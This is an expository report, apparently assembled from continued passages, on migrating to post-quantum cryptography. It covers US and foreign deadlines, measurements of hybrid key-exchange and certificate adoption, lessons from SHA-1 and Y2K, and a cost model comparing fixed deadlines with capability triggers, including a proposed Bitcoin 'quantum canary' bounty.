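| Average amount of traffic exposed | 2 years' worth | 5 years' worth |
| Chance that someone can forge signatures before migration ends | 10% | 30% |

Waiting five years and then migrating over five has the same effect as a ten-year migration, if the old methods stay in use until the end. The hospital might still wait if it expected better or cheaper tools, as some organisations did with Y2K, but it would have to weigh those savings against three more years of exposed records.

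If all these probabilities were halved, there would still be a 25% chance that some records will be exposed if migration takes five years and a 35% chance if it takes ten. For signatures, the chances would fall to 5% and 15%. The dispute over dates therefore matters more for an organisation that only needs to replace its signatures, since it might reasonably accept a 5% risk. A hospital with records that must stay private for ten years would have good reason to change its encryption now, even at the lower probabilities.

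## Government and company deadlines for migration, 2015 to 2026

The NSA announced in August 2015 that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms but gave no date. By October 2026, Ivezic had counted 162 official milestones in 24 jurisdictions and noted that regulators kept setting earlier dates (*PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, 2026). The most important milestones are calendar mandates, which require organisations to finish migrating by a stated date regardless of what quantum computers can do by then.

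### The first American dates

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10) of 4 May 2022 set the first general date. Its goal was to remove "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035" from federal systems. The words "as is feasible" gave agencies wide discretion. Agencies also had no standard to install yet, because NIST did not choose its first schemes until two months later and did not finish the standards until 2024.

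That September the NSA published a stricter schedule for national security systems, which include classified networks and many military ones. It required software signing and network equipment to use only quantum-resistant algorithms by 2030, and browsers, servers, cloud services and operating systems to do so by 2033. The NSA later required most new equipment bought for these systems to comply from 1 January 2027.

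Software signing had an early deadline because devices with a built-in key for checking updates may keep accepting RSA signatures for decades. Suppliers could also start immediately, since NIST had approved two hash-based signature schemes for such uses in 2020.

### NIST's timetable for retiring RSA

NIST originally set its 2030 date to guard against attacks by ordinary computers. It rates a 2,048-bit RSA key at 112 bits of security, meaning that an ordinary computer would need roughly 2¹¹² operations to break it. NIST had long planned to forbid public-key schemes of that strength from 1 January 2031.

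*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a November 2024 draft of NIST's Internal Report 8547, proposed relaxing that plan. The plan would have made many organisations switch to longer RSA keys by 2031 and then replace RSA altogether a few years later. The draft would instead let them keep using 112-bit schemes after 2030, at their own risk, while they moved straight to PQC. It would disallow all quantum-vulnerable public-key schemes after 2035, the year given in NSM-10.

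NIST published the final version of IR 8547 on 27 October 2026. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size, including those with more than 112 bits of security. Including the stronger keys makes more sense against a quantum computer, because longer keys add little protection from Shor's algorithm.

An agency that signs documents with RSA on a low-risk system may continue from 2031 to 2035, while RSA is "deprecated", but the data's owner must assess the risk and decide whether to accept it. From 2036 RSA is "disallowed", and the agency may not use it to sign anything new. NIST has a separate status, "legacy use", for algorithms that agencies may use only to check old signatures or decrypt old files.

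The five years between the two dates are for lower-risk systems that are hard to change, as The Vanguard USA reported. They do not extend the earlier deadlines the White House had set that June for sensitive systems.

### Executive Order 14412 and the OMB memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives agencies until 31 December 2030 to use PQC for key establishment and until 31 December 2031 to use it for signatures. These deadlines cover two groups of systems:

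- High-impact systems, where an agency has judged that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do severe damage.
- High-value assets, which are information or systems that the government has designated as especially important.

Two days later OMB told agencies how to carry out the order. Its director, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, added other systems with highly sensitive data and any that an agency thinks a CRQC could easily attack. Agencies should also include systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030. The memorandum, M-26-15, divides the work into five phases:

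1. In 2026 and 2027, agencies list their systems, assess the risks and appoint people to run the migration.
2. In 2027 and 2028, they run pilots and move some priority systems early.
3. From 2028 to 2030, they move key establishment on all priority systems.
4. In 2031, they move signatures on the same systems.
5. By 2035, they move everything else, taking account of risk and of what suppliers can sell them.

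The first two phases resemble GAO's plan for Y2K, but the last is much looser than anything in that plan. An agency still using RSA on an unimportant system in 2035 could argue that it had followed the memorandum if it had no suitable product to buy, even though NIST's rules would disallow RSA on that system.

The order's deadlines and the memorandum do not cover national security systems, which follow the NSA's schedule, but the order requires the NSA's director to report to the president every year on those systems' migration progress. The order also depends on "the availability of appropriations", so Congress could slow the work by not funding it.

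Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October 2026, to submit plans aligned with NIST's Internal Report 8547. The final version of the report came out five days after the deadline. An agency that had followed the draft might have planned to keep stronger RSA keys until 2035 without a risk assessment, and would then have to correct its plan.

### What reaches contractors

Federal deadlines do not automatically bind private companies, as National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* (2026) explains. The order uses procurement to reach some of them. It gave the council that writes federal purchasing rules 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose that "covered contractors" comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. A proposal binds nobody until the council adopts it, and the order doesn't define "covered contractors".

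As worded, the order would give contractors less time than agencies to adopt post-quantum signatures. It requires contractors to follow all applicable PQC standards by the end of 2030. Two of the three existing standards are for signatures, which agencies have until the end of 2031 to adopt. The council could correct this when it writes the rule.

Government purchasing may affect suppliers sooner, because OMB told agencies to ask for PQC when they buy products in categories where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists it as available. Companies also have a legal reason to prepare. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and National Law Review suggests that a migration plan could count as such a measure. This legal pressure resembles the pressure that auditors and lawyers put on directors before 2000, but it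 is much weaker so far.

### Dates in other countries

The dates below come from guidance and announcements issued in 2024 and 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Australian Signals Directorate and France's cyber security agency, ANSSI. IO+'s *Big Tech urges post-quantum cryptography switch amid AI threat* (2026) reports that EU member states adopted a joint roadmap in June 2025.

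| Authority | Dates | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, civilian agencies | Priority systems: end of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures. The rest: 2035 | Binding on agencies if Congress provides the money |
| United Kingdom | Plan by 2028, highest priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 | Guidance |
| European Union | Start by end of 2026, critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses by end of 2030, as much of the rest as feasible by 2035 | Roadmap agreed by governments, not a law |
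| France | From 2027, no new applications for ANSSI's security approval without PQC. From 2030, buyers should avoid products without it | A condition for suppliers that want approval, advice for everyone else |
| Australia | Plan by end of 2026, start by end of 2028, finish by end of 2030 | Part of the government's security manual, binding on private firms only where a law or contract makes it so |

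Australia has the earliest final date because it doesn't allow an extra five years for less important systems. France instead uses product approvals. ANSSI, its cybersecurity agency, can't make a hospital replace its equipment, but it can refuse to approve a new firewall, which the hospital will eventually need.

Britain's NCSC has since given its "by 2031" deadline as 1 January 2031, one day after the American deadline for key establishment. The original wording could have meant the end of that year.

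The European Commission proposed a Quantum Act on 25 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026), the act is meant to build up the industry, strengthen supply chains and prepare for quantum attacks on security. It is still a proposal, so the 2025 roadmap remains the EU's main timetable.

### The 2029 targets

In March 2026, Google set itself a 2029 deadline for migration, and its researchers published their estimate of what it would take to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Google attributed the deadline to progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and to falling estimates of what an attack would need. In April, Cloudflare set the same deadline for both encryption and authentication, citing the new estimates from Google and the neutral-atom researchers.

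In the plan Microsoft published in August 2025, 2029 was originally the date by which customers would be able to start using the new cryptography in its main services. The company planned to finish its own products and services by 2033, which it chose to be two years ahead of the governments that had set a 2035 deadline.

Google's March announcement gave 2029 as the year to finish migrating. National Law Review reports that industry leaders including Google say a CRQC could arrive as early as 2029, but a migration deadline is not a forecast of when a CRQC will arrive, because a company that takes a threat seriously tries to finish before the threat is likely. Craig Gidney of Google did not expect a CRQC by 2030.

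These companies can also migrate faster than most organizations. Google makes a popular browser and runs many of the servers it connects to, so it can change both ends of a connection without waiting for a supplier. A government department with a twenty-year-old benefits system can't do that, so Google's target of 2029 is a poor guide to how soon the department could finish.

### What the dates rest on

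A manager who used Mosca's inequality would forecast when a CRQC will arrive, subtract the years that data must stay secret, and finish migrating by the resulting date. The American dates can't have come from that calculation. OMB wrote that progress might produce a CRQC "in the coming decade", which means by about 2036. A priority system that switches at the end of 2030 could still send a record with the old encryption that December. If the record has to stay secret for ten years, it is safe only if nobody has a CRQC before December 2040. The same record sent in 2035, on a low-risk system that switches that year, needs protection until 2045.

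The dates fit the forecast better for most signatures, because recording today's traffic doesn't help an attacker forge them. The priority systems would be safe if no code-breaking quantum computer arrived before 2032. That is plausible, but quantum computing companies' roadmaps, taken at face value, suggest the first one could arrive between 2027 and 2033.

The time needed for migration explains the 2035 deadline fairly well. Earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years. Counted from August 2024, that range ends between 2034 and 2044, so meeting the 2035 deadline would require the largest migration so far to go about as quickly as the fastest earlier ones. The 2030 deadline allows only six years and four months from the same date, and it is realistic only because it covers just part of the government's systems. According to The Vanguard USA, NIST wrote that the deadlines "leave little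 margin".

Equipment replacement cycles shaped the NSA's schedule and the French purchasing dates most clearly. They also appear in M-26-15, which directs agencies to add PQC when they replace hardware or move systems to the cloud. Adding it then is cheaper than running a separate project, but a device bought in 2026 without PQC may not be due for replacement until after the deadline.

It is harder to prove that other governments copied NIST's date. Australia, Britain and the EU all chose a date around the end of 2030 for their most important systems within about eight months of NIST's draft, but they may have agreed about the risk and preferred a round number. The White House later chose the same year in its order. PostQuantum.com's *NIST IR 8547* (2024), updated after the order, argues that the order in effect turned NIST's proposed date into a deadline. The order doesn't mention NIST's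 timetable, but the inference is reasonable because OMB's memorandum, published two days later, told agencies to follow that timetable.

If so, one of the main deadlines for the quantum threat began as a judgement about how long 112-bit keys would resist ordinary computers. The date is still useful, because suppliers sell the same products in many countries and a shared deadline gives them one date to work towards. But it is weak evidence about when a CRQC will arrive, so a board would be mistaken to treat 2030 as a forecast.

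### Which dates moved

The target for sensitive federal systems changed the most, moving from 2035 to 2030 and 2031. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* describes this as a recalibration now that agencies can work from finished standards. The order cites the danger of large quantum computers and of "harvest now, decrypt later", but no particular machine or estimate. Google and Cloudflare, by contrast, justified their dates with new research.

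NIST, however, postponed one deadline. It had planned to forbid 112-bit public-key schemes from 2031 but now allows them, with a risk assessment, until the end of 2035. It made the change because of the migration, without any better evidence of the schemes' strength.

Ann Dunkin, who was chief information officer at the Department of Energy under Biden, told FedScoop that 2031 was "too late. Way too late", because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. Migrating a year earlier would protect another year of traffic. But agencies might miss an earlier deadline too, and it would put little pressure on them if they all expected to miss it.

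### The warnings of late 2026

Two announcements within three days tested these timetables. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers based on the work of an internal AI model, including a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A weakness in those problems would undermine the replacements that organisations are meant to install under all the deadlines. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that, at the sizes in the standards, the new method would need far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The panel and the NCSC both advised organisations to keep migrating and to make sure they could change algorithms quickly, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

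On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned about the old cryptography. National Law Review's *6 Steps Businesses Can Take to Heed Recent Federal Warning* (2026) confirms that the warning was joint and gave advances in AI as the reason. IO+, which uses an AI news editor under human supervision, reports that the warning followed undisclosed mathematical discoveries by AI companies and that RSA and elliptic curves were the most immediate concern. The NSA said there was no immediate widespread threat. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible.

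The NCSC responded the next day by restating its timetable. It wanted organisations with valuable data or critical systems to concentrate on the work due by 1 January 2031, and most others to take "a measured approach".

Outsiders can't judge the discoveries while they stay secret. If AI found a practical way to break RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers, the order of the deadlines would no longer make sense. Governments gave signatures an extra year, and low-risk systems until 2035, on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature without a quantum computer. Anyone who learned the new method could forge signatures immediately, so agencies would have to replace encryption and signatures at the same time.

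## How far migration has got and why it is slow

By early December 2026, 73% of connections from people's browsers to Cloudflare used post-quantum key establishment, but only 18% of Cloudflare customers' own servers supported it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*.

When a visitor's browser connects to Cloudflare, Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from the website's origin server over a second connection. If the origin server supports only the old methods, an eavesdropper on that connection can still record traffic to decrypt later. Both percentages also leave out signatures, which websites have barely started to replace.

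### Hybrid key exchange

Nearly all of the web's post-quantum traffic uses X25519MLKEM768. Like Google's 2016 test, it is a hybrid that runs an old method alongside a new one, in this case X25519, a form of Diffie–Hellman on an elliptic curve, and ML-KEM-768.

1. The browser sends a list of the methods it supports, an X25519 value and an ML-KEM public key.
2. A server that supports the hybrid replies with its own X25519 value and a secret encrypted with the ML-KEM key.
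3. Both sides now share two secrets, one from each method, and derive the key for their traffic from the two together.

An attacker needs both secrets, so a flaw in ML-KEM alone would not expose the traffic to an ordinary computer.

A server that doesn't support the hybrid picks an older method from the browser's list, and the page loads as usual. Browser makers and server operators could therefore each turn it on without agreeing on a date. Y2K teams rarely had this freedom, because a system that began sending four-digit years could crash a partner's system that expected two.

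A connection can use post-quantum encryption only if both ends support it. Cloudflare enabled it for all the websites it serves in 2022, but in March 2024 only about 2% of its connections over TLS 1.3, the current version of the web's encryption protocol, used it. Browsers then added support, and Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* lists Chrome 131, Edge 131 and Firefox 132 among the versions that have it. The share of human traffic using post-quantum encryption was 29% at the start of 2025 (InfoQ, 2025) and over 65% in April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026).

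Most browsers update themselves, so a few companies could change hundreds of millions of devices without asking their owners. Apple did much the same with its 2025 operating systems. Żarski and colleagues report that these systems use hybrid key exchange by default for web connections and in iMessage. Apple makes the messaging app and runs its servers, so it did not have to wait for anyone else.

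The change also added almost no delay for users. Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, timed connections to 328,290 websites with X25519 alone and with the hybrid. The median time was 32 milliseconds either way. Google had earlier measured a 4% increase in Chrome, which is too small for most people to notice.

### What scans of servers found

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested a million popular web domains from 11 places around the world in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. About 684,000 of them accepted TLS 1.3 every time. The share of these that chose the hybrid by default rose from 31% to 47% and then to 49%.

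The group excludes some of the most outdated servers. Post-quantum key exchange works only with TLS 1.3, and about 75,000 of the excluded domains did not accept that version. In March 2026, 34% of the full million domains were confirmed to use the hybrid.

Most owners of websites with post-quantum encryption probably did nothing to get it. Wickramasinghe and colleagues inferred from network data who controlled each website's encryption settings, and attributed 94% of the post-quantum domains to providers such as Cloudflare and Fastly. More than 75% of provider-managed domains used hybrid post-quantum encryption, compared with fewer than 10% of owner-managed domains.

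SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, gives a better view of what organisations run themselves. In *Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure*, Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026) examined 1.52 million SSH servers on 16 February 2026 and found that 45% offered a post-quantum method. They work for Bitsight, which sells security assessments of other companies and so benefits from interest in the subject, but they publish their counts.

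Almost all of those servers offered a lattice scheme called Streamlined NTRU Prime, which is not a NIST standard. Only 6% of all the SSH servers offered ML-KEM. The widely used program OpenSSH had included the NTRU scheme in 2022, so many administrators probably got it in a routine update without deciding to migrate.

The SSH scan also covered 27,012 organisations. About 60% had no post-quantum SSH server, while 23% had it on nearly every server. Haque and colleagues interpret this as a split between organisations that have not started migrating and a smaller group that has finished. Some of the split must result from the way adoption is measured, because an organisation with only one server can score only 0% or 100%. More than half of the organisations in education and telecommunications had at least one post-quantum SSH server, compared with 25% to 35% in finance and healthcare. Revenue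 and number of employees made little difference.

A separate Bitsight scan found much lower figures for other services. Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, tried 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven services. Post-quantum key exchange worked on 9% of the web servers, under 1% of the mail servers and one of 8,602 remote-desktop servers.

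The 9% figure is probably too low. Many addresses host many websites and respond properly only if the visitor names one, which this scan apparently did not do. When the team tested 11,048 Cloudflare addresses without naming a website, only 437 used the hybrid, and most of the others never completed a TLS 1.3 connection. When the team named the websites, 9,297 of 11,979 used the hybrid. But a server that isn't behind a large provider usually hosts few sites, so this problem is less likely to explain the low figures for mail and remote access.

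The table puts the measurements together. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* compiled the figure for all requests from Cloudflare's public data.

| Measure | Date | Share with post-quantum key establishment |
|---|---|---|
| People's browser connections to Cloudflare | December 2026 | 73% |
| All requests to Cloudflare, including bots | July to September 2026 | 57% |
| Popular domains that always accepted TLS 1.3 | March 2026 | 49% |
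| SSH servers | February 2026 | 45% |
| Cloudflare customers' own servers | December 2026 | 18% |
| Web servers, tested by address | Published November 2026 | 9% |
| Mail servers, tested by address | Published November 2026 | Under 1% |

Someone who quotes the top row as the progress of the whole migration is describing the part that was easiest to change.

### Certificates have barely changed

A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a certificate authority signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found no post-quantum signatures among the 684,000 domains in any of their three rounds.

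Certificates lag behind partly because of the decision to replace key establishment first, but they are also harder to replace. A hybrid key exchange protects every connection that uses it, but a post-quantum certificate protects nobody while browsers still accept the old kind, because an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old one. Certificate authorities, websites and browsers therefore all have to support the new signatures, and then browsers have to reject the old ones.

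The new signatures are also large. A website sends several signatures and keys when a visitor connects, and Tom's Hardware puts the total with ordinary post-quantum certificates at about 15 kilobytes. Cloudflare plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates instead. The certificate authority arranges a batch of certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top hash. If the browser already has the signed top hash, the website sends only the hashes that link its certificate to it. For a batch of a million certificates, that takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

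On 3 December 2026, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for full migration, including certificates, from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. Two days earlier, it had assured customers in *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) that Anthropic's new attacks on lattice problems would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run. The company had no new date for a CRQC, but it seems to have decided that unexpected mathematical advances had become more likely.

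Signatures also protect remote logins and software updates, and Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) lists both, along with the long-lived keys behind them, as targets for anyone with a CRQC. Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare expects attackers to save the first scarce machines for the most valuable keys, because stolen passwords and unpatched software are easier ways into everything else. An organisation could therefore start with a short list of keys, but it has to know where they are.

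### What federal agencies have done

American agencies are still mostly planning and listing the cryptography they use. In its July 2024 strategy, the White House called this inventory "a key baseline for successful migration" (White House, 2024). In May 2026, FedTech still described it as the first step (FedTech, 2026). Bill Newhouse of NIST told the magazine that agencies had to work out which cryptography protected each of the high-value assets they had already listed.

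In the OMB memorandum he signed the next month, Vought asked agencies for more lists and a plan. According to *What OMB M-26-15 Means for Federal Migration*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to the government, each plan must name the tools used for the inventory and explain how the agency will make its systems crypto-agile, meaning easy to switch to different algorithms. Vought also told the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for other agencies, to set up a working group on digital identity. The group first met on 12 August, with 40 people from 17 agencies (GSA, 2026).

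None of this shows how many federal systems have changed. GAO, which became the Government Accountability Office in 2004, reviewed the leadership and planning of the national strategy in November 2024 but did not test systems, and its main finding was that nobody was in charge. The Quantum Insider's *GAO Warns of Quantum Threat to U.S. Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that GAO thought the Office of the National Cyber Director was best placed to lead but had not yet taken on the role.

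Public websites are the part of government that outsiders can measure. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found the hybrid on 38% of 18,178 government domains worldwide, compared with 59% in finance and 68% in online shopping. Among the leading government domains in each country, the figure was 57% in Australia and 47% in Britain, but below 7% in Canada, Germany and India. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026), a scan of 32,011 domains, also found that banks, governments and defence organisations were behind cloud companies. A benefits database or a military radio is much harder to change than a website, so the share of all government systems that have migrated is probably lower than these percentages.

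### Whether the missing date explains the delay

If migration were slow mainly because nobody knows when a CRQC will arrive, as is often said, organisations with official deadlines should be further ahead.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues found no sign of this. In countries with a target of 2030 or 2031, an average of 32% of leading domains used the hybrid, compared with 46% in countries with later targets. The difference comes mostly from how many websites use large providers. Among domains that owners managed themselves, 9.6% used the hybrid in countries with earlier targets and 8.4% in countries with later ones. Among Cloudflare's customers, the shares were 93.5% and 94.1%.

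This is a weak test of whether deadlines work. The earliest was still more than four years away, and few bound private companies. The comparison also grouped the United States with the countries that had later deadlines, because President Trump did not order the 2030 deadline until June 2026. The comparison does show that announcing a date had not yet made owners change their servers.

Late standards explain more of the delay, but only for some organizations. Cloudflare and OpenSSH deployed post-quantum key exchange in 2022, two years before NIST finished ML-KEM, because they could replace an early scheme in a later update. A federal agency that may buy only approved cryptography had good reason to wait, as did a maker of pacemakers, which are hard to update.

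Products took longer still. OpenSSL, which handles encryption for a large share of the world's servers, added NIST's three standards in April 2025. Microsoft's .NET followed in November 2025. Java gained the basic algorithms in March 2025, but built-in hybrid key exchange for TLS arrived only with version 27 on 15 September 2026. Large companies tend to stay on Java's long-term-support releases. By the end of September, Oracle had only announced plans to add hybrid key exchange to those releases, so a bank with thousands of Java programs had good reason not to have finished migrating.

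But a lack of products doesn't explain why so few owners changed their web servers, because by March 2026 OpenSSL had supported the standards for almost a year. Wickramasinghe and colleagues conclude that owners needed tools and instructions as well as software. Many owners also wait for the supplier of their operating system to release a packaged version, so they probably spent part of that year waiting.

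Dependencies cause another delay. A program written in PHP or Node.js usually gets its encryption from whichever version of OpenSSL is on the machine, so the same program may have post-quantum encryption on one server and lack it on another. As Żarski and colleagues point out, an inventory has to record the library's version as well as the program. Y2K teams had a similar problem when they found that programs depended on undocumented software.

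Some hardware cannot be upgraded. Żarski and colleagues give 10 to 15 years as the service life of devices such as smart-city sensors, and decades for industrial equipment. Old controllers may lack the memory or speed for the new algorithms, and a radio link that sends a few dozen bytes at a time has trouble with a 2,420-byte signature. For such equipment they suggest a gateway, a newer machine placed in front of the old one that applies post-quantum encryption to anything leaving the site. Y2K teams built similar "bridges" between systems with two-digit and four-digit years. The old machine's link to the gateway remains exposed to anyone inside the site.

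Cost matters most for this equipment. The White House estimated in 2024 that the federal migration would cost $7.1 billion over about ten years, and The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Federal Agencies Brace for $7.1 Billion Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* reports that systems with algorithms built into hardware or firmware account for a significant part of the cost. The estimate leaves out national security systems, and GAO considered it uncertain. Federal agencies spent $8.34 billion on Y2K in about half the time, and a dollar was worth more then. Even if the new estimate triples, as the Y2K one did, the government has paid for a comparable repair before. The total is therefore less of an obstacle than each manager's need to find money for work with no visible result.

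Weak incentives may be the hardest cause of delay to remove. A hybrid of the old and quantum-resistant methods adds nothing that users can see, and a company that stays with the old method loses no customers. A hospital would have to pay for migration in 2027, but patients would be the ones harmed if their harvested medical records were decrypted in 2045. Even with a firm deadline, a manager may prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

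### What happened with SHA-1

The replacement of SHA-1 shows how slowly cryptography can change even with a deadline and a substitute. Certificate authorities once used this hash function when signing certificates. They signed a certificate's hash rather than the certificate itself, so anyone who could make two certificates with the same hash could get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other.

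In 2005 a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang showed how to find two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash with much less work than SHA-1's designers had intended. The stronger SHA-2 family already existed. NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 after 2010, but later let them continue until the end of 2013. The major browsers did not reject SHA-1 certificates until 2017. That February, Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first pair of files with the same SHA-1 hash. In 2022 NIST gave the remaining users until the end of 2030 to stop using it, 25 years after Wang's result.

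Some of that waiting was reasonable, because for most of the period an attack would have been very expensive. NIST's date had given owners a reason to plan, but the last public websites changed when browsers announced that they would show visitors a warning instead of the page.

NIST's estimate that earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years fits this history, and the current change is larger. SHA-1's replacement was another hash function that did the same job but had a somewhat longer output. ML-KEM and ML-DSA send far more data than the methods they replace and sometimes require a different protocol. GAO's *Quantum Cybersecurity Strategy* cites some experts who expect a CRQC in 10 to 20 years. If both ranges were right, anything that must stay secret long after the migration would be at risk.

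The estimate could still hold despite the web's quick start. TLS 1.3 reached 48% of websites within two years and four months of its publication in 2018. Hybrid key exchange reached 47% 15 months after NIST published its standards, though Cloudflare had started two years before that. Large providers drove both changes. But more than seven years after TLS 1.3 appeared, tens of thousands of popular domains still did not support it, and they can't use post-quantum key exchange until their owners upgrade.

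### How the pressure differs from Y2K

Y2K had a known date for decades, but organisations did very little for most of that time. Browser makers and Cloudflare started deploying post-quantum encryption without a known deadline. A known date is therefore not enough to make people act, and it is not always necessary.

In the late 1990s, auditors began to ask companies whether they would survive the arrival of 2000. The equivalent question now would be whether a company's secrets will survive a code-breaking quantum computer that may arrive in 2031, in 2045 or never. An auditor deciding whether to approve this year's accounts has no clear use for the answer. Without a known date, the people who could put pressure on managers have less power to do so.

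The quantum threat is also harder to demonstrate than Y2K was. A Y2K team could set a clock forward and show the board a machine failing. Nobody can stage a quantum attack on a company's real encryption, so a security team has to argue from mathematics. Progress on public servers is easy to check, however, because anyone can test whether a server uses the hybrid, and Cloudflare Radar offers a free tool for it. In the 1990s Congress had to rely largely on agencies' self-reported figures. A legislator who wanted to grade agencies today could scan their websites in an afternoon, though not their internal networks.

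The threat of lawsuits puts less pressure on companies to prepare than it did before 2000. A customer whose deliveries stopped in January 2000 would have known when it happened and which supplier to blame. If an intelligence service copies someone's records in 2026 and decrypts them in 2040, that person may never find out, and would struggle to prove which connection leaked them. Companies can therefore expect to pay for few of the losses.

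Government supervision of the quantum migration has also been looser than it was for Y2K, when agencies reported every quarter and both OMB and a House subcommittee publicly ranked them. Since June 2026 agencies have had a schedule of phases with dates, but the first phase consists of lists, assessments and appointments. The order's purchasing rules may eventually put pressure on contractors, as audit letters did on suppliers before 2000.

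Suppliers have also helped by making the change themselves. Most websites with post-quantum encryption got it from a provider, just as many late starters on Y2K got a corrected product from the manufacturer. This works well where one company can update many customers at once, but it does little for a water company with its own controllers or a ministry that runs software no one else uses.

A deadline would probably help these organisations most, because their work is expensive, takes years and has to compete for money with repairs to systems that are already broken. The evidence that deadlines help is indirect, since no two groups of organisations have faced the same migration with and without one. American agencies may soon provide a better comparison. They have to replace key establishment on their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030 but have until 2035 for the rest, and both sets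 of systems include old software and awkward hardware. If the sensitive systems are far ahead by 2029, the earlier deadline will be part of the reason, although those systems will also have had more money and attention.

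## Fixed dates compared with capability triggers

The American migration deadlines apply regardless of what quantum computers can do by 2030. Governments could instead have chosen a capability trigger, a rule that requires action once someone demonstrates a specified capability. A trigger avoids most of the spending if the threat never arrives. But the demonstration has to come early enough to leave time for the work, and replacing encryption can take decades.

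### How much warning is enough

Suppose an insurer keeps its old encryption until it sees a warning signal, such as a public demonstration of a quantum computer breaking a short key. Migration then takes eight years, and each record must stay private for ten years after it is sent. The last record sent with the old encryption must therefore stay secret until 18 years after the signal. Waiting is safe only if the signal comes at least 18 years before a quantum computer can break that encryption.

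Let L be the lead time, the number of years between the signal and the machine. If data must stay secret for X years and migration takes Y years, as in Mosca's inequality, secrets are safe only if L is at least X + Y. For most signatures X is zero, so L only has to be at least Y, or eight years for the insurer.

If a CRQC arrives in 2034, the eighteen years of warning needed would have had to start in 2016, when no experiment was impressive enough to persuade a board to replace its encryption. For long-lived secrets, a signal strong enough to convince people will almost certainly come too late.

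The lead time also has to cover the years people take to decide how to respond to the signal. Browser makers, for example, took 12 years to act after the 2005 attack on SHA-1.

An organisation usually can't change X, but it can shorten Y by preparing. If the insurer lists its systems, replaces old hardware and tests the new software in advance, the final switch might take two years instead of eight. It would then need 12 years of warning for its secrets and two for its signatures.

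### What waiting costs

An invented example shows when waiting is worth the risk. In it, a planned migration costs 1 unit, a rushed migration after a warning costs 1.5, and the harm if a code-breaking quantum computer arrives before migration is finished is 20. Acting now costs 1 in every case. Waiting costs nothing if the threat never comes, 1.5 if it comes with enough warning to migrate, and 20 if it doesn't.

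The expected cost of waiting is p × (1.5w + 20(1 − w)), where p is the chance that the threat arrives and w is the chance of enough warning if it does.

- With a 50% chance of the threat and a 70% chance of enough warning, waiting costs 0.5 × (1.05 + 6), or about 3.5. Acting now is much cheaper.
- With a 10% chance of the threat and a 95% chance of enough warning, waiting costs 0.1 × (1.425 + 1), or about 0.24. Acting now costs four times as much.

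If there is a 50% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer, waiting is cheaper only if the chance of enough warning is above 97%. If there is a 10% chance, the chance of enough warning only has to be above 54%. Two people who agree on the odds of a quantum computer can therefore disagree about whether to wait if they differ on how likely enough warning is.

The model assumes that acting now gives complete protection, which an early move to SIKE would not have done. It also leaves out false alarms, which lead people to pay for an unnecessary rushed migration, and better tools, which made late Y2K repairs far cheaper than early ones. These simplifications bias the model towards acting now or towards waiting to different degrees, and nobody can say in advance which will matter most.

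The model also adds up everyone's costs as if they all fell on one person, but a hospital would bear the cost of 1 and its patients would bear most of the cost of 20.

### A bounty for the first quantum attack

The most detailed proposals for a quantum trigger come from people who work on Bitcoin. Bitcoin relies on signatures, and its public ledger contains no encrypted secrets, so it only has to meet the easier condition, that L is at least Y. But no authority can order the change. Bitcoin's rules change only when enough of the people who run its software adopt new ones, which has often taken years.

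*Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Signature Lifting* (Sattath and Wyborski, 2023) proposes a "quantum canary", named after the birds miners used to detect gas. The canary is a puzzle that ordinary computers can't solve but that a quantum computer could solve before it was able to attack Bitcoin. Solving it means forging a signature on a smaller elliptic curve of the same kind as Bitcoin's. The first solver would receive 20,000 newly created bitcoins, worth about $1.4 billion at the price implied by *PACTs* (2026), an article from the investment firm Paradigm.

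About two months after someone claimed the bounty, the network would stop accepting ordinary signatures for old coins. Owners could still spend most of these coins through a slower procedure. They would commit to a payment first and reveal its details later, which would prevent a thief with a quantum computer from spending the coins first. Coins whose public keys had appeared on the blockchain before 2013 would become unspendable unless their owners had already moved them.

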